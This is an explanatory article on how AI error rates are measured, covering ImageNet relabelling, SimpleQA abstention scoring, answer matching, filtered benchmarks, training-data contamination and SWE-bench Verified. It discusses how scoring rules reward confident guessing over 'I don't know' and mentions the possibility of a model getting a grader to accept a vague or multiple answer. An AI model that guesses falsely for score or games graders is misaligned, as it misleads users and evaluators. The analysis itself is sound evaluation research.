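GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, the best supervised model, stays at 90%. The gap between them shrinks from 13.7 to 7.7 points, although neither model has changed.

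EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 are supervised models trained on ImageNet's own labelled photographs. Those labels came from the same process as the test labels and share many of their quirks. For example, almost all the photographs in the class "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets. A model trained on them learns to answer "black-footed ferret" for a pet, and the old test labels count that answer as correct. A model that learned the names from other data is unlikely to make the same mistake, so it loses marks under the old labels and regains them under corrected ones.

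The last column fits this explanation. Where the old label was wrong, the supervised models do worse than all four multimodal models, although they are far ahead overall. EVA-02 stays at 90% because two changes nearly cancel. Its answers count as right only under the old labels for about 5.8% of the photographs, and only under the new labels for 5.7%.

Correcting the labels reversed the models' order on one small group of images, 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert relabelled. EVA-02 was more accurate than GPT-4o under the old labels (73.6% to 64.2%), but GPT-4o was more accurate under the expert's labels (84.3% to 80.5%). GPT-4o's lead is only six photographs, so the two models may be equally good at identifying these animals, but the old labels had made GPT-4o look clearly worse.

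### How far to trust the new labels

To help annotators remember the 1,000 classes, the labelling tool showed them the top 20 model predictions for each photograph. Kisel and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the labels, but say that it prevented many omissions. Annotators probably notice a valid label more often when it is on the screen, so the bias favours the models that supplied the suggestions and others that give similar answers.

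The scoring rule is more questionable. The annotators found no valid label for 1,345 photographs, or 4.3% of the set, and Kisel and colleagues count every answer to these as correct. Excluding them would raise GPT-4o's error rate under the new labels from 17.6% to 18.4% and EVA-02's from 10.0% to 10.4%, which hardly changes the gap between the two models. The rule could affect the reported gains more. A model that had missed all 1,345 under the old labels would gain 4.3 points from the rule alone, and GPT-4o's total gain is 6.0 points. Excluding these photographs under both sets of labels would give a cleaner comparison.

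The annotators' corrections also contained errors. In a second round, they reviewed photographs for which they had rejected the old label. They saw the old label, their own new label, and answers from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 in random order, without knowing the source of each. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, they adopted its answer or added it to their own for 52.6% of the photographs with a single label and 49.5% of those with several. They found their first correction completely wrong for about half of the single-label photographs.

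These are the hardest photographs in the set, so the labels as a whole are much better than that. After the second round, GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2,972 photographs rose from 34% to 55%, which would raise its accuracy on the full set by about two percentage points. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o had a different prompt in this round. The round was also selective, like the review of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes. GPT-4o's true error rate under these rules is probably a little below 17.6%, but a full review might also lower the other models' error rates.

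### Credit for answers that are right but too general

When a model answers "dog" and the label is a breed, mapping assigns the answer to one of the breeds, and text inclusion marks it wrong. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead gave partial credit to such answers from a camera that names objects for young children. GPT-4 compared each answer with the label and gave 1 point for a synonym, 0.8 for a broader or narrower term, and 0 for anything else.

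On ImageNet, InternVL2.5 matched the exact label for 15.5% of the photographs and Qwen2.5-VL for 18.7%. Their similarity scores were identical, at 55.8. With partial credit from this judge, InternVL2.5 scored 54.7 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 45.7, so InternVL2.5 led by nine points despite having fewer exact matches.

The credit given for a general answer determines when a model should guess a specific one. Suppose an image shows a dog, and the model estimates that "pug" has a probability p of being right. Answering "pug" earns p points on average, while "dog" always earns 0.8, so the model should name the breed only if p is above 0.8. If general answers earned half credit, the threshold would be 0.5, and if they earned none, the model should always guess.

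A score of 0.8 is very generous for a vague answer. A system that says "animal" for every animal scores 0.8, but few people would prefer it to a system that names the exact breed or species three times out of four and is wrong the rest of the time, which scores 0.75. The judge also compares only two nouns and isn't given the photograph, so if a picture labelled "vegetable" shows carrots, "bok choy" still scores 0.8.

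Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, score correctness and specificity separately. Correctness is the share of answers that aren't wrong. Specificity is the average credit among those answers: 1 for an exact or narrower name, 0.75 for a closely related broader category, 0.5 for a much broader one such as "dog" for a Samoyed, and 0.25 for declining to answer. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. The system that always says "animal" gets 1 for correctness and 0.5 for specificity, for a combined score of 0.67. The one that names three quarters of the animals exactly gets 0.75 and 1, for a combined score of 0.86, so it ranks higher despite its lower correctness. Correctness should never be reported alone under this scheme, because a system that declined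 every question would score 1.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues work out the credit from a taxonomy. They count the categories on the path from the top of the tree to the answer, and on the path to the label. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that is also on the label's path. It falls when the answer contains something false. Hierarchical recall is the share of the label's path that the answer covers, and it falls when the answer leaves something out. In an invented tree with the levels thing, animal, dog and breed, the schemes compare like this:

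| Answer for a pug | Yi and colleagues | Angheben and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pug" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "dog" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "animal" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "beagle" | 0 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only the taxonomy distinguishes "dog" from "animal" here. A false answer such as "beagle" also gets credit under the taxonomy, because a beagle is at least a dog. In one example from Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, naming a French château instead of Stirling Castle gets 0.83 for both precision and recall. The scores also depend on how finely the taxonomy is divided. If it also had the levels "mammal" and "carnivore", the recall of "dog" would rise from 0.75 to 0.83.

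These averages are no longer error rates, and a single figure can't show whether a model is often vague or often wrong. Reporting the share of wrong answers separately from the share of correct but general ones solves this, and lets readers decide how much to value a general answer. On photographs of cars and aircraft, Angheben and colleagues found that almost 75% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL 7B were much too broad. The answers were considerably more specific when they took the best of 64 attempts per photograph, which suggests that the model can produce more specific names than it usually does. But choosing the best attempt requires the correct label, as with the "optimistic" annotator on ImageNet.

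### The missing human error rate

Conti, Kisel, Yi and their colleagues measured how far models are from each other and from the labels. They did not ask people to name the same photographs under the same rules, so their results give no human error rate for open naming.

The best ImageNet labeller's 2.7% error rate can't stand in for the missing human figure, because it was measured with a different answer key and under different test conditions. Ordinary people might do very badly under some of these rules. Asked what type of object is in a photograph of a car, most would presumably say "car". Text inclusion would then give them an error rate near 100% on a collection whose labels state the make, model and year. LLaVA-OneVision could therefore be answering much as people do, even with its 100% error rate on cars and aircraft.

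*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that older models described one set of whole scenes poorly compared with people, while multimodal language models produced descriptions similar to people's. The study counts an object as relevant if a person's reference description mentions it, so the answer key again comes from people. The result makes it plausible that newer models have closed much of the gap in noticing objects, but the study doesn't measure how often they or people would name a single object wrongly.

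The open-naming results also don't reflect current systems. Kisel and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and left out GPT-5 because problems with its API made reliable testing difficult.

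## Short factual questions and the choice not to answer

A question like "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has one right answer, Michio Sugeno. This avoids the problem of several answers being correct, as when "pug" and "dog" both describe the same animal. People and models can answer such questions in their own words, and evaluators can still use a short answer key. But a person or model can also answer "I don't know", and the error rate then depends on how evaluators count that response.

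The example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that a model must answer without looking anything up. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues published it for OpenAI in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

### Getting to one answer per question

Human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote the questions. Each question had to specify the kind of answer wanted. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with a city or a law firm, so a trainer had to ask for one or the other. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season.

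A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer thought the answer was indisputable and permanent, and the trainers' sources included at least two different websites.

To measure the remaining error, they gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third trainer. The automatic grader marked 56 of this trainer's answers wrong, and the researchers read all 56:

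| What had gone wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| The question or the key was faulty | 28 |
| The grader had rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The trainer had given an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The trainer had contradicted their own source | 6 |

One faulty question asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015. From the 28 faults, Wei and colleagues estimated the key's error rate at about 3%. The true figure may be higher, because they only examined answers that disagreed with the key. If all three trainers had relied on the same mistaken web page, nobody would have noticed, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

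### What the revision removed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a revision from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut the set to 1,000 questions:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Source website restricts use by AI developers | 809 |
| Too many questions with this type of answer or topic | 637 |
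| Very similar to another question | 431 |
| Ambiguous, or sources disagreed | 145 |
| Leading models all answered correctly | 73 |

Most of the removals changed the mix of questions. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all its answers were dates. A model that was poor at dates would therefore have scored lower than on a more varied set.

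The 145 ambiguous or disputed questions were 12% of the 1,218 left at that stage, four times the share that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues checked the questions differently, using several models with web search, and the questions left were no longer a random sample of the original set.

The new key also accepts a range of values for many numerical questions. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the answer in the key is 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, and the old grader marked it wrong. The new key accepts anything within about 5%, but still requires the exact number for small counts.

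### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

SimpleQA's grader is a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the reply. It marks a reply correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, and not attempted if it does neither. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the grader on two.

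The revised instructions count a reply that offers two possible answers without choosing between them as not attempted, whereas the original instructions counted it as incorrect. A model that hedges in this way therefore gets a lower error rate even though it answers no more questions correctly.

Let c, i and n be the shares of questions that a system answers correctly, answers incorrectly and does not attempt. The usual measures are then

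- accuracy: c
- error rate: i
- correct given attempted: c/(c + i)
- F-score: 2c/(1 + c + i), the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted
- penalty score: c − p × i, where p is the number of points lost for a wrong answer.

The error rate equals one minus accuracy only when every answer is graded either correct or incorrect. When there is a third grade for declining to answer, reporting accuracy alone treats "I don't know" the same as a false answer.

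Suppose that systems A and B each get 40 of 100 questions right. A guesses whenever it doesn't know, while B usually declines.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 60 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate | 60% | 10% |
| Correct given attempted | 40% | 80% |
| F-score | 40% | 53% |
| Penalty score, p = 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Penalty score, p = 9 | −5.0 | −0.5 |

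The two systems have the same accuracy, although A gives six times as many false answers. If B guessed on its 50 blanks and got five right, its error rate would rise from 10% to 55%, but a leaderboard that shows only accuracy would show B improving from 40% to 45%.

The F-score also rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected score, but the threshold is usually lower. If the F-score is calculated from numbers of questions instead of shares, a guess with probability q of being right adds 2q on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The guess therefore raises the score on average whenever q is more than half the current F-score. That threshold is 27% for B, so B could raise its F-score with guesses that are wrong more than twice as often as they are right.

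The penalty score has no such loophole, but someone has to choose p. At p = 9, a system has to get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to beat one that never answers, and none of the models tested in 2024 did.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two real models much like A and B. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

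Models from different companies also vary widely in how often they decline. These are some of the scores on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, without search or other tools, so they do not describe the models of 2026:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
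| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of 13 models by F-score and had the lowest error rate. It chose to answer about a third of the questions, presumably the ones it was surest of, and scored 54.1% on those. GPT-5 answered nearly all of the questions and scored 53.8% on those it attempted. These figures don't show how Claude would have done on the questions it skipped.

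### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because of how tests are usually scored. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know", even when the guess is a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit. Developers who want good scores on these tests therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't change this as long as the main tests reward guessing.

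Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. The instructions state a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (At t = 0.75 it is 3 points, though the paper prints 2.) One model could in principle be best at every threshold, because it would know which one applied.

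The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that an incentive exists. Developers can evidently resist it, since Claude Opus 4 declined almost two thirds of the questions even though most tests in the field penalize declining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for confident falsehoods alongside this one: a proof that no language model can be free of such errors on all inputs, and training on the judgements of human raters, who prefer answers that agree with them. New scoring rules would not change either.

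The remedy also depends on whether a model can predict its own errors. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, but every model was overconfident. The researchers also asked the same question 100 times and found that answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency was roughly equal to its accuracy. So models have some usable information about their own reliability, at least on questions of this kind.

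Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models act on a stated threshold. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models and 1,000 short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Moon also varied the wording of the prompt on half of the questions. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold.

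In another experiment, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked them whether to give it. The models scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. They barely used the threshold even when they were given the probability, so poor knowledge of their own reliability was not their only problem.

These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later tried stated thresholds on four frontier models. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by declining everything. Writing the rule into the prompt doesn't seem to be enough so far. Penalising wrong answers on the main leaderboards could still affect how developers train and select models, but none of these experiments tests that. Evaluators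 can already publish all three shares so readers can apply whatever penalty suits their use.

### Answer matching and multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions need no language model as grader, because a simple rule can check a letter. But they put the right answer in front of the model, together with clues about which answer it is. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the options alone give away. They trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question:

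| Test | Accuracy from random choice | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

The right option in a multiple-choice question may be the odd one out or differ in style from the wrong ones. A language model wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this makes the right ones easier to spot.

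The model had been trained on other items from the same kind of test, so these figures are higher than an ordinary model would reach. Without that training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that sees the question may answer it without using the clues in the options. The table shows how well a model could score without understanding the questions, but doesn't show how much any particular model relies on those clues.

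In answer matching, the model is given only the question and answers in its own words. A second language model then checks whether the reply means the same thing as the reference answer. SimpleQA's grader works this way. With a reference answer, the grader doesn't need knowledge of the subject, as it would in the more common practice of judging replies without one.

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

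| Way of marking | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3, a large model | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Judging each option separately put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often counted different problems as correct.

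No program can check answers to science and general knowledge questions, so people graded the replies. The best matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Moon's results are similar. A language model given the reference answer agreed with checked human verdicts on 97.1% of 240 replies, while a rule that looked for known wordings agreed on 83.8%.

This is much better than Llama did when grading image names, and the questions are probably the main reason. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of them and left a larger share of science and engineering questions. People and matching models also used the same reference answers, so an error in those answers would have misled both, and comparing their grades would not have revealed it. The study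 also didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a wrong answer, for instance by giving a vague reply or several answers at once.

Models usually make more errors when they have to write their own answers than when they choose from options, so a test that looks almost solved as multiple choice can still be hard in free-answer form. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best models they tested got 60%.

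In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop for a newer model. GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% on 200 questions about spatial relations in videos when given answer options, and 45.0% on the same questions in free form. A language model graded the free-form answers, and a second one agreed with it on 96% of the decisions about full credit. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives the 10.5-point difference a 95% interval of about 1 to 20 points.

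Li and colleagues think the options help the model reach answers it couldn't produce unaided, but luck alone could explain the gain. Guessing at random gives a score of about 31% on the full test. If GPT-5.4 had kept the 45% it got right without options and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored about 62%, more than it actually did.

A fifth of the free-form answers were partly right, which multiple-choice letters could not show. One example placed the pillows side by side in rows but missed the triangular arrangement. Giving these answers half credit raises the free-form score to 55.0%, almost the same as the score with options. This match is a coincidence, because a different amount of partial credit would give a different score.

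Five people scored 92.2% on the full test, but with options, so their score can't be compared with the model's 45.0% in free form.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

SimpleQA's trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong. Most of those answers came from versions of GPT-4. This filter raises the error rate and makes the test more useful for comparing strong models, since questions that they all answer correctly don't help distinguish them.

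The revision shows the effect on a small scale. Before the last step, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 58.4% on 1,073 questions. Haas and colleagues then dropped the 73 that several leading models had all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6%. If a test's builder drops a share d of the questions, all of which a model had right, its error rate rises from e to

e/(1 − d).

Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its error rate e was about 41.6%. With d = 6.8%, the formula gives 44.6%, and the reported score implies about 44.4%. The error rate rose even though the model's answers stayed the same. Just before this, accepting a wider range of numbers in the answer key had the opposite effect, raising the score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

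The original rule for SimpleQA was much stricter. In an invented pool of 1,000 questions, half are easy, with a 5% chance that a model errs, and half are hard, with an 80% chance. The model's error rate on the pool is 42.5%. If four similar models answer each question independently, and the builder keeps only the questions that at least one model gets wrong, about 93 easy questions and 499 hard ones remain. A fifth model of the same ability has an error rate of 68% on those 592 questions.

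Selecting questions that models fail also tends to select faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and the question stays in. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions from the same source page, they preferred ones that three models had all missed. This may partly explain why they later found problems with 12% of the remaining questions.

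An error rate on SimpleQA therefore does not estimate how often a model misinforms its users. Even a test that starts from users' interests can end up unrepresentative of what they usually ask. For one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), researchers collected questions that reflected what many users wanted to know, then kept only those that were still hard for models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card similarly describes safety tests built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

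### Human level with and without a search engine

The closest figure to a human error rate on SimpleQA is the third trainer's 5.6%. Correcting the grader's 15 mistakes lowers it to 4.1%, and also excluding the 28 faulty questions lowers it to 1.3%, or 13 errors in 972 questions.

GPT-4o's error rate in the same paper was 60.8%, but the trainer could consult web pages and GPT-4o could not. The selection of questions also favoured people. A question was included only if two people with web access had given the same answer and at least one model had got it wrong, so the third trainer never saw the questions that the second had got wrong.

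Neither paper tested people without reference works, who would be doing the same task as the models. They would presumably fail most of the questions, such as one asking for the first and last name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. But most people would also know that they didn't know. Someone who got 2% right and 3% wrong and declined the other 95% would be far behind GPT-4o in accuracy, which is 38.2% for the model, but would also have a far lower error rate than the model's 60.8%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, this person would still be ahead, at −0.01 against −0.23. Whether GPT-4o is above or below human level on SimpleQA thus depends on how much worse an evaluator considers a false answer than no answer.

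A model could instead use the same search engine as the trainer. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools answer the revised questions almost perfectly. The test then mostly measures the ability to find and read the right page. People and models both do this so well that the difference between the two could easily be smaller than the errors in the answer key and the grader.

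## Test items already seen in training

Contamination, where a test question and its answer were in a model's training data, can give the model much the same advantage on SimpleQA as looking up the answer with web search.

Suppose a model remembers a share c of the test items and gets all of those right. If the remembered items are otherwise like the rest, then

observed error = (1 − c) × true error,

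where the true error is the model's error rate on similar items it has never seen. With c = 30%, a true error rate of 20% becomes 14%. Out of 1,000 items, the model would have missed 200, but it remembers the answers to 60 of them.

The people who supply a human baseline usually see the items for the first time. If they err on 15%, the model in this example seems slightly ahead of them, but it would be five points behind on new items. A model with a true error rate m looks equal to people with an error rate h when the contaminated share c is 1 − h/m. It takes less contamination to hide a gap that is smaller relative to m, so c is 25% for error rates of 20% and 15%, but only 17% for rates of 6% and 5%.

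An evaluator who knew c, the share of test items the model remembers, could estimate its true error rate by dividing the observed rate by 1 − c. But c is very hard to find out, because a model may not remember an item that was in its training data. The effect also depends on which items it remembers. If a model with a true error rate of 20% remembers 30% of the items, its observed rate stays at 20% if it would have got those items right anyway, but falls to zero if they include every item it would have missed.

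### New problems to match an old test

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. A model writes out its working in its own words, and a simple rule takes the last number in the reply as the answer. By June 2024 the best models' reported accuracies were above 95%, and many researchers suspected that some models had seen the problems in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k.

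Scale AI, the data company where Zhang and colleagues worked, paid people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Someone else then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those also passed a quality audit. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers discarded another 170 problems to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K.

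They then compared the old and new problems with two groups of people who had not written any:

- Nineteen people saw sets of five problems, four old and one new, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, for a reward. They solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.

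The new problems therefore looked like the old ones and seemed about as hard, or slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues then tested more than 60 models. These are some of the error rates, all for models from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Old problems | New problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 56.3% | 64.3% | +8.0 points |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 17.4% | 24.6% | +7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 43.4% | 49.6% | +6.3 |
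| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.8% | 31.0% | +6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 6.9% | 7.1% | +0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 14.7% | 14.6% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 7.7% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.8% | 17.6% | −2.2 |

Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. If memorization explains the whole change in error rate, the formula implies that Math-Shepherd had memorized 29% of the old problems and Yi-6B-Chat only 12%, although Yi-6B-Chat's error rate rose by more percentage points.

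The result for a single model can depend heavily on the prompt, so the pattern across families is more reliable than any one row of the table. With different worked examples and another answer format, the rise for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 to 2.3 points, while Math-Shepherd's stayed at about 7. DeepSeek-Math did three points better on the new problems than on the old ones with the first prompt, and six points worse with the second. Its error rate on the old problems fell from 81% to 24% with the second prompt, probably because the marking rule had rejected many right answers for being in the wrong format.

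### Evidence that models remembered the problems

A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it tends to assign higher ones to text from its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems, adjusted for length. Models that found them more probable also tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract calls this number r², but the body of the paper describes it as the correlation itself. That is a fairly weak relationship, and the exceptions are informative:

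- Mixtral-8x22B found the old problems least probable of all the models, and its instruction-trained version found them most probable. Both lost only two or three points.
- Math-Shepherd lost a lot although it found the problems fairly improbable. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about the solutions.
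- The Llemma models found the problems probable but lost almost nothing. Their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on problems written in the style of GSM8K, or chosen model versions by their GSM8K scores. Either would lower the error rate on GSM8K more than on new problems.

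Equal scores on old and new problems don't prove that the training data excluded the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that didn't score lower on the new problems, and its developers are unlikely to have protected only their largest model from contamination. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong model learns to do the arithmetic and no longer needs to remember the answers. In that case, the test still measures the model's ability fairly.

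Even the models that lost the most accuracy could solve many new problems. Phi-2 got about half of them right, roughly as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times as large.

### Harder items or remembered ones

A higher error rate on new items can simply mean that the new items are harder. A model's own scores can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same two numbers. People who have seen neither set can help, as in this invented example:

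| Explanation | Model, old items | Model, new items | People, old items | People, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new items are harder | 14% | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| The model remembers old items | 14% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

If people's error rate also rises by six points on the new items, greater difficulty is enough to explain the model's increase. If people's error rate stays the same, difficulty for people can't explain the increase. If people's error rate rises by two points and the model's by six, about four points remain unexplained, assuming that the extra difficulty affects both equally. That assumption is rough, because harder items may add more errors for whichever of the two is weaker.

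The human check in GSM1k was too small for such a calculation. The 14 people solved about 57 old and 61 new problems in total. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the average number solved per person differs by 0.3, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +1.0. People could therefore be noticeably slower or faster on the new problems than on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues also measured speed under pressure and did not report an error rate. If people err on about 10% of the items, an evaluator needs about 1,700 human answers on each set to measure the change in error rate to within two percentage points.

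A new test set can also be harder for machines but not for people, as ImageNetV2 seems to have been. A study therefore needs a second control besides the human group: models that can't have seen the old items.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference in accuracy between the old and new problems. But the largest GPT-2 model got fewer than 1% of either set right, so it could hardly have done worse on the new one. The results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are better evidence that the new problems aren't harder for language models in general, because if they were, these models would probably have lost accuracy as well.

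### Tasks older and newer than the model

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, studied a broader kind of contamination, in which the training data contains examples of the task with their answers, even if it doesn't contain the test items themselves. Researchers often call a test "zero-shot" if they give the model no examples of the task, or "few-shot" if they give it only a few. Neither label is accurate if the model was already trained on such examples.

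Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, including five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets from 2009 to 2023. In each dataset, the model has to choose a label, for instance whether a film review is positive. For every pair of model and dataset, they checked whether the dataset appeared before or after the model's developers collected their training data. It appeared before in 136 pairs and after in 56. They then checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label.

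Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. In the GPT-3 series, a later version also did better than an earlier one on datasets from before 2021 but worse on those from 2021 onwards. This is suspicious because a general improvement should have helped on both.

To address the objection that newer datasets might be harder, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K. For the remaining datasets, they found no relation between a dataset's age and the accuracy of models trained specifically for it (R² = 0.001). This is useful evidence, but a task can be easy after training and still hard without examples, and the study had no human control group.

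They saw no sign of contamination in 51 pairs, and the model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them. They had started with 56 newer pairs and removed five because the model could write examples of the task when asked. A capable model might invent such examples from a description, so this rule may have removed some pairs in which the model was just good at the task. Most of the remaining models were also weak by later standards. The result was a good reason to distrust some scores from the GPT-3 period, but it doesn't show that later models need contamination to do well on new tasks.

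A dataset's publication date is also an imperfect guide to whether a model has seen it. One newer dataset, on statements by the US central bank, was tested on GPT-3 models by its creators before they published it. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests to update its models.

### Software tasks with public solutions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems in public software projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. Many different changes could solve the same problem, so the changed program is graded on whether it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in 2024, and developers widely used it to report progress. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*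 (2026).

Its staff had audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the report. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report didn't specify.

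These faults raise the error rate of any honest solver. They affect about 82 tasks (16% of the full set) that OpenAI calls extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. The best published error rate at the time was 19.1%, so a model had little room to improve without knowing things the task doesn't reveal.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the report left out, and linked it to a particular release of the software. If GPT-5.2 had failed all 31, its error rate would have been 6.2 percentage points higher. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of memory, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses and memory may have helped on ordinary tasks too.

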